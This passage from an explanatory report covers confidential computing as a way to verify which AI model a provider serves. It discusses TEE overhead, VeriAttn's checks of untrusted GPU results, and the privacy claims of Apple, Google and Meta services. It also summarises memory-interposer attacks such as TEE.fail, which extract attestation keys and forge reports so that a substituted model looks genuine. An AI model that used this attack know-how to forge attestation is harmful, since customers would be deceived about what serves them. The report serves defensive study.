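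Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if confidential computing appears to add little overhead. But they publish their bad results along with the good ones. A customer whose provider runs unpatched software should expect results like the bad ones.

When Chrapek and colleagues split a large model across two Intel processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% and SGX's reached 230%. For small jobs, though, a protected processor was up to 50% cheaper to rent than a protected H100. The processor also offers stricter protection, because the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs. The B200 does encrypt those links. Intel supported the study, but the study's main finding in favour of processors applies only to small models and light workloads.

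### Checking an untrusted GPU

Many GPUs have no protected mode. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, in which an ordinary GPU does most of the computation and an attested TDX virtual machine checks its results.

VeriAttn concentrates on attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. This involves large multiplications, and the TEE can check those with secret random numbers, as in the proof systems described earlier. It allows a small tolerance $\epsilon$, because a GPU's rounding varies. If $E$ and $V$ are the matrices to multiply, $\hat U$ is the GPU's result and $w$ is the secret random vector, the TEE accepts when every entry of

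$$E(Vw) - \hat U w$$

is within $\epsilon$ of zero.

Exponentials need a different check. The GPU receives scores $s_i$ and should return $y_i = e^{s_i}$. The TEE chooses secret whole numbers $a_i$ and tests whether

$$\log \prod_i y_i^{a_i} = \sum_i a_i s_i,$$

again within a tolerance. If the scores are 1 and 2, an honest GPU returns 2.718 and 7.389. With the secret numbers 3 and 1, both sides equal 5. A dishonest GPU could multiply its first result by 1.1 and divide its second by 1.1, which leaves their plain product unchanged. But the left side of the test would then be 5.19, and the TEE would reject the results. The TEE needs only one logarithm for a whole row of scores, while recomputing the row would take an exponential for every score.

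For Qwen3-14B and a prompt of 6,000 tokens, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while recomputing them took 2.34 seconds. Chen and colleagues also added random errors of at least 0.01 to the GPU's results. VeriAttn caught all 4,000 corrupted runs and rejected none of 4,000 clean ones. The test is weaker evidence that VeriAttn would catch an attacker who keeps each change within the tolerance.

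With prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as running the whole model inside the TEE. It was about 100 times as fast as the proof system zkLLM. Chen and colleagues compared it only with other ways of verifying a model, so the results don't show how much slower VeriAttn is than an ordinary GPU server.

VeriAttn leaves the user's data unencrypted on the GPU. It would suit a customer who runs an open model on somebody else's hardware and worries more about false results than privacy. The TEE still has to report a digest of the weights, because a GPU can run a smaller model in place of the requested one and compute its answers correctly.

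### What deployed services let outsiders check

The largest services use TEEs mainly to promise privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the user's device. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and record it in a tamper-proof public log. Apple devices send data only to servers that can attest to running software in that log. Outsiders can therefore inspect the published software for code that would store or leak a user's request.

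In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. These measures would make it harder to slip a compromised machine into the system.

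Apple's stated requirements concern what happens to user data. The company says it will publish all binaries (the finished programs), but the announcement doesn't offer users a way to identify the weights behind an answer. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download each release and run it on a Mac with demonstration models, which helps them study the software but doesn't show which weights Apple uses in production.

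Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing make similar promises. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a blog post from December 2025, quotes Meta's claim that not even Meta or WhatsApp can read the messages its AI processes. That privacy claim would be just as true if Meta replaced the model. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes even Private AI Compute's privacy assurances as difficult to verify.

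Smaller companies that serve open models come closer to identifying the model. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* says customers can check each response against an attestation report, a signed receipt and a digest of the response. But the registry shows serious gaps in such services. In one 2026 snapshot, only one of 22 entries passed every required automated check. Many of the others failed because the service was unreachable or didn't supply the evidence in the expected form, so failing doesn't necessarily mean that a service is insecure. Tinfoil's entries all failed the automated checks, for example, although the service did well in the manual audit.

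Other gaps undermined the attestation itself. NEAR AI's gateway checked that the servers behind it used genuine, up-to-date TDX hardware, but it had no list of approved software, so a server running any program would have passed. Phala's verification tool read the statements from Intel's and Nvidia's attestation services without checking their signatures. Several models sold through the platform RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in as administrator. The measurement correctly included this back door, but a client that accepted the measurement was still exposed to it.

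Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes running its models in TEEs as a way to improve the security of the company's weights and its users' data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how such a system could protect both the provider and the user. The provider encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a server that passes attestation, so the server's owner can't copy the weights. The user separately checks that the server runs the approved model and software.

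Anthropic's announcement doesn't offer that second check to Claude's customers. The December 2025 post gave a probability of about 70% that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Even then, customers could verify which model answered only if the companies also published a digest for each model version and included it in the attestation.

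## Does attestation hold when the attacker owns the machine?

A hardware attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. The processor is supposed to keep that key from everyone, including the server's owner. But when a model may have been substituted, the owner is often the suspect. A provider that owns its servers can open them and attach equipment to the memory, with no time limit, and chip makers don't promise that their processors will withstand this. Intel says its server memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection if that person alters the memory or restores old contents.

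### Three attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. The attacks worked even though the processor encrypts protected data before it reaches the interposer.

| Attack | Memory | Protection it broke | What the device does | Cost of equipment |
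|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Reads encrypted data | Under \$1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects memory requests, so the attacker can read and change data | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads encrypted data | Under \$1,000 |

SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX, and DDR5 is the newer type of memory. The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed it with British colleagues. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM evaded the check for tampered memory that runs when a server starts. The device behaves normally at first but later "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

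In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the attack that affects the most servers. They say it applies to nearly every server TEE on the market. Earlier work had put the cost of reading memory traffic this way at about \$170,000. The team did it for less than \$1,000, though they also needed control of the server's operating system, which a provider already has on its own machines.

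### Why the encryption leaks

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit *deterministic* encryption. The encrypted value $c$ depends only on the key $k$, the memory address $a$ and the data $v$:

$$c = E_k(a, v).$$

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value in memory is the same both times. Suppose a program writes four answers to one address in turn, each "yes" or "no", and an observer sees the encrypted values 7F, C2, 7F and 7F. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the first, third and fourth answers are the same. If the observer learns by other means that the first answer was "yes", they can work out the other three.

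Signing software has the same problem when it processes a secret number a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to choose which stored value to read. An observer who can tell which value it read each time can reconstruct the secret number and, from it, the signing key.

Including something that changes with every write, such as a counter $t$, would hide the repetitions:

$$c = E_k(a, t, v).$$

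Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied its encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that variation on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

### What a stolen key allows

Intel certifies a key in each machine, and that key certifies a second key that signs attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key from fully updated TDX machines with Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate". They could then sign reports on any computer, with no protection running.

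Someone who holds the signing key can fill in every part of an attestation report, including the measurement of the software and the digest of the weights. A provider could run an 8-billion-weight model, enter the digest of the 70-billion-weight model the customer ordered, and pass every check in the normal attestation sequence. A team got a report with nonsensical measurements accepted as UpToDate, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

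The researchers also tested a language-model chat interface built with dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX. The interface passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran on an unprotected GPU. A dishonest model provider would want to do something very similar.

Protecting only the attestation keys wouldn't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also took a blockchain network's secret key directly from the protected program that held it, and extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. An operator who stole a server's connection key this way could show customers the server's genuine report while answering them from a different machine.

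### The borrowed GPU report

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's protected mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

The processor and the GPU each supply a report, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that the GPU's report isn't bound to the virtual machine using the card. An attacker can therefore pass off a report from a protected GPU in another building as one from the GPU doing the work. Chuang and colleagues paired such a report with their forged processor report, and the client couldn't tell that the two came from different computers.

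The industry is working on combined reports. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) drafts a format for Microsoft's Azure cloud that requires the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs to be cryptographically bound and verified together. Intel (2026) already offers a service that checks an Intel virtual machine and Nvidia GPUs in one procedure. Verifying the components together should prevent an operator from mixing reports, as long as the processor's report is genuine. An operator who has stolen the processor's key could presumably forge the link to the GPU as well.

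### Out of scope

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

Intel had published this limit in 2021, so it was not an after-the-fact excuse. But its marketing was less clear. In a white paper on TDX, Intel claims some defence against attacks on the memory connection, including capturing and aliasing data (making two addresses lead to the same place), and excludes only the replay of old contents. A customer who read that could reasonably have expected more protection.

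Intel recommends a memory integrity mode, available on its two latest server generations, as additional protection against Battering RAM's redirection. That mode detects altered data, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who only reads the data. Intel's announcement lists both generations among the processors that TEE.fail affects.

Vendors can usually fix software flaws. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in the library that clients use to verify its attestation reports, and released an update. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so that weakness will last as long as the hardware does. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. The Ritual developer describes research on open chips designed to destroy their keys when someone probes them, but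 expects it to take years.

### Tying a report to a known machine

Even if the hardware can't resist its owner, customers can check who the owner is. Every major server TEE includes a unique chip identifier in its reports or certificates. Sakurai proposes that an organization with well-guarded data centres sign a certificate for each chip it operates. The client verifies the hardware report as usual, then checks that its chip identifier also appears in one of these certificates.

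Checking that a trusted organization has certified the server's identifier works even against an attacker with a stolen key. The chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, so a key extracted from a server in someone's garage is tied to that server's identifier, which no trusted organization has certified.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | State of development |
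|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD, Arm | Prototype |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or a party acting for it | Intel | Draft standard with free tools |
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for registered cloud companies | AMD | Part of AMD's firmware specification |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organizations, partly through witnesses who inspect the hardware | Intel and AMD | Early; only the witness stage operates |

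Sakurai's check added about five milliseconds on Intel machines rented from Google and Microsoft. The Arm version ran only in an emulator. These experiments measured speed and didn't include an attack, so the scheme's security depends on the argument and on the organization's guards.

Customers also have to decide whose signature to accept. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), warns that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. A model provider that owns its servers could truthfully certify that it owns them, but this would not reassure a customer who suspects the provider.

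Revoking keys helps only after somebody notices a theft. An attack that only reads memory can leave the machine's trust rating unchanged, as it did on the UpToDate machines. Sakurai's scheme lets an organization withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker, such as when it sells a server. Intel's draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. It advises keeping endorsements valid for less than five years, but five years is the default in Intel's tool. An owner can also reset an Intel machine, which gives it a new identifier and makes old endorsements useless.

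Blockchain networks have largely fallen back on restricting who may take part, though several had previously let anyone with a valid report join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks already had such controls or added them. Secret Network, for example, admits machines hosted on Azure automatically but requires a whitelist or a vote for others. Apple similarly keeps a ledger of the Google hardware that Private Cloud Compute uses.

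### A remote intruder

Attestation gives the most assurance against someone who breaks into a provider's network but has no physical access to its servers. Even an intruder who controls the host's operating system may be unable to read the protected memory. Replacing the model would change the digest that the client checks.

Software attacks can still defeat this protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one from May 2026 that extracts from AMD's EPYC Milan processors the secret used to derive the report-signing key. This gives customers reason to be wary of reports from that generation.

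An intruder can also bypass the provider's hardware by buying a server, extracting its key at home, and redirecting customers to a fake service that presents forged attestation reports. A client that trusts any genuine Intel chip will accept these reports. Checking them against a list of the provider's chips prevents this, and is well worth doing because each check takes only a few milliseconds.

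### A rogue employee of the hosting company

An employee may be able to reach the machines, but large data centres make a physical attack difficult. The Ritual developer lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access controls at Google. The employee would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. TEE.fail also requires changes to the operating system, so a technician without administrator rights would need an accomplice.

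But the attack itself takes only about 15 minutes, according to the developer, and the stolen key belongs to a chip on the approved list. The employee could then forge reports from anywhere until the company revoked that chip's certificate. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers inside the organization from the scheme's guarantees.

An administrator might not need physical access. When a virtual machine starts, its host gives it configuration tables, which can contain code that the virtual machine runs with access to its private memory. The forum post says the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced BadAML, an attack that works through these tables, on an AMD server. Measuring the tables reveals tampering only if the client knows the correct values, and Google's cloud had not published signed values for them when the post appeared.

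Attestation gives good but incomplete protection against employees, and it protects better at a large cloud company than at a small host with a few racks. An employee has little to gain from making a provider's model cheaper to run. They would more likely aim to steal data or change particular answers, and a customer may never notice either.

### A dishonest provider with its own servers

None of these obstacles applies to a provider that attacks its own hardware. It has physical access to the machines, it can take months, and the cost is small. If a smaller model saves \$1 per million tokens, \$1,000 of equipment pays for itself after a billion tokens, about half the number that Liu and colleagues' decoy relays carried.

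On current hardware, a valid report from such a provider is therefore not much stronger evidence than the provider's word. It still rules out some honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong weights, because the unmodified software would report the wrong digest. It also makes cheating harder to excuse. A provider caught substituting a model can often blame a misconfigured router, but it can't extract a hardware key and forge reports by accident. Engineers would have to do that work, and any of them might reveal it.

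Sending the same request to several providers, as in refereed delegation, can still expose a false answer. But the Ritual developer points out that this weakens privacy, because each additional provider could leak the request. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem with hardware but require much more computation.

The situation improves if the provider rents its servers from a cloud company and can't enter the building, because it would then need that company's help to attach anything to the memory. But the customer needs evidence that the model runs there. When the developer compared the large clouds, Google didn't sign any statement that a TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its data centres, so a report from a copy of Google's firmware running elsewhere would have looked the same. Microsoft did sign one for Azure. However, Azure's hardware measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer,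 and outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches the published source code, so the customer has to trust Microsoft instead of the model provider.
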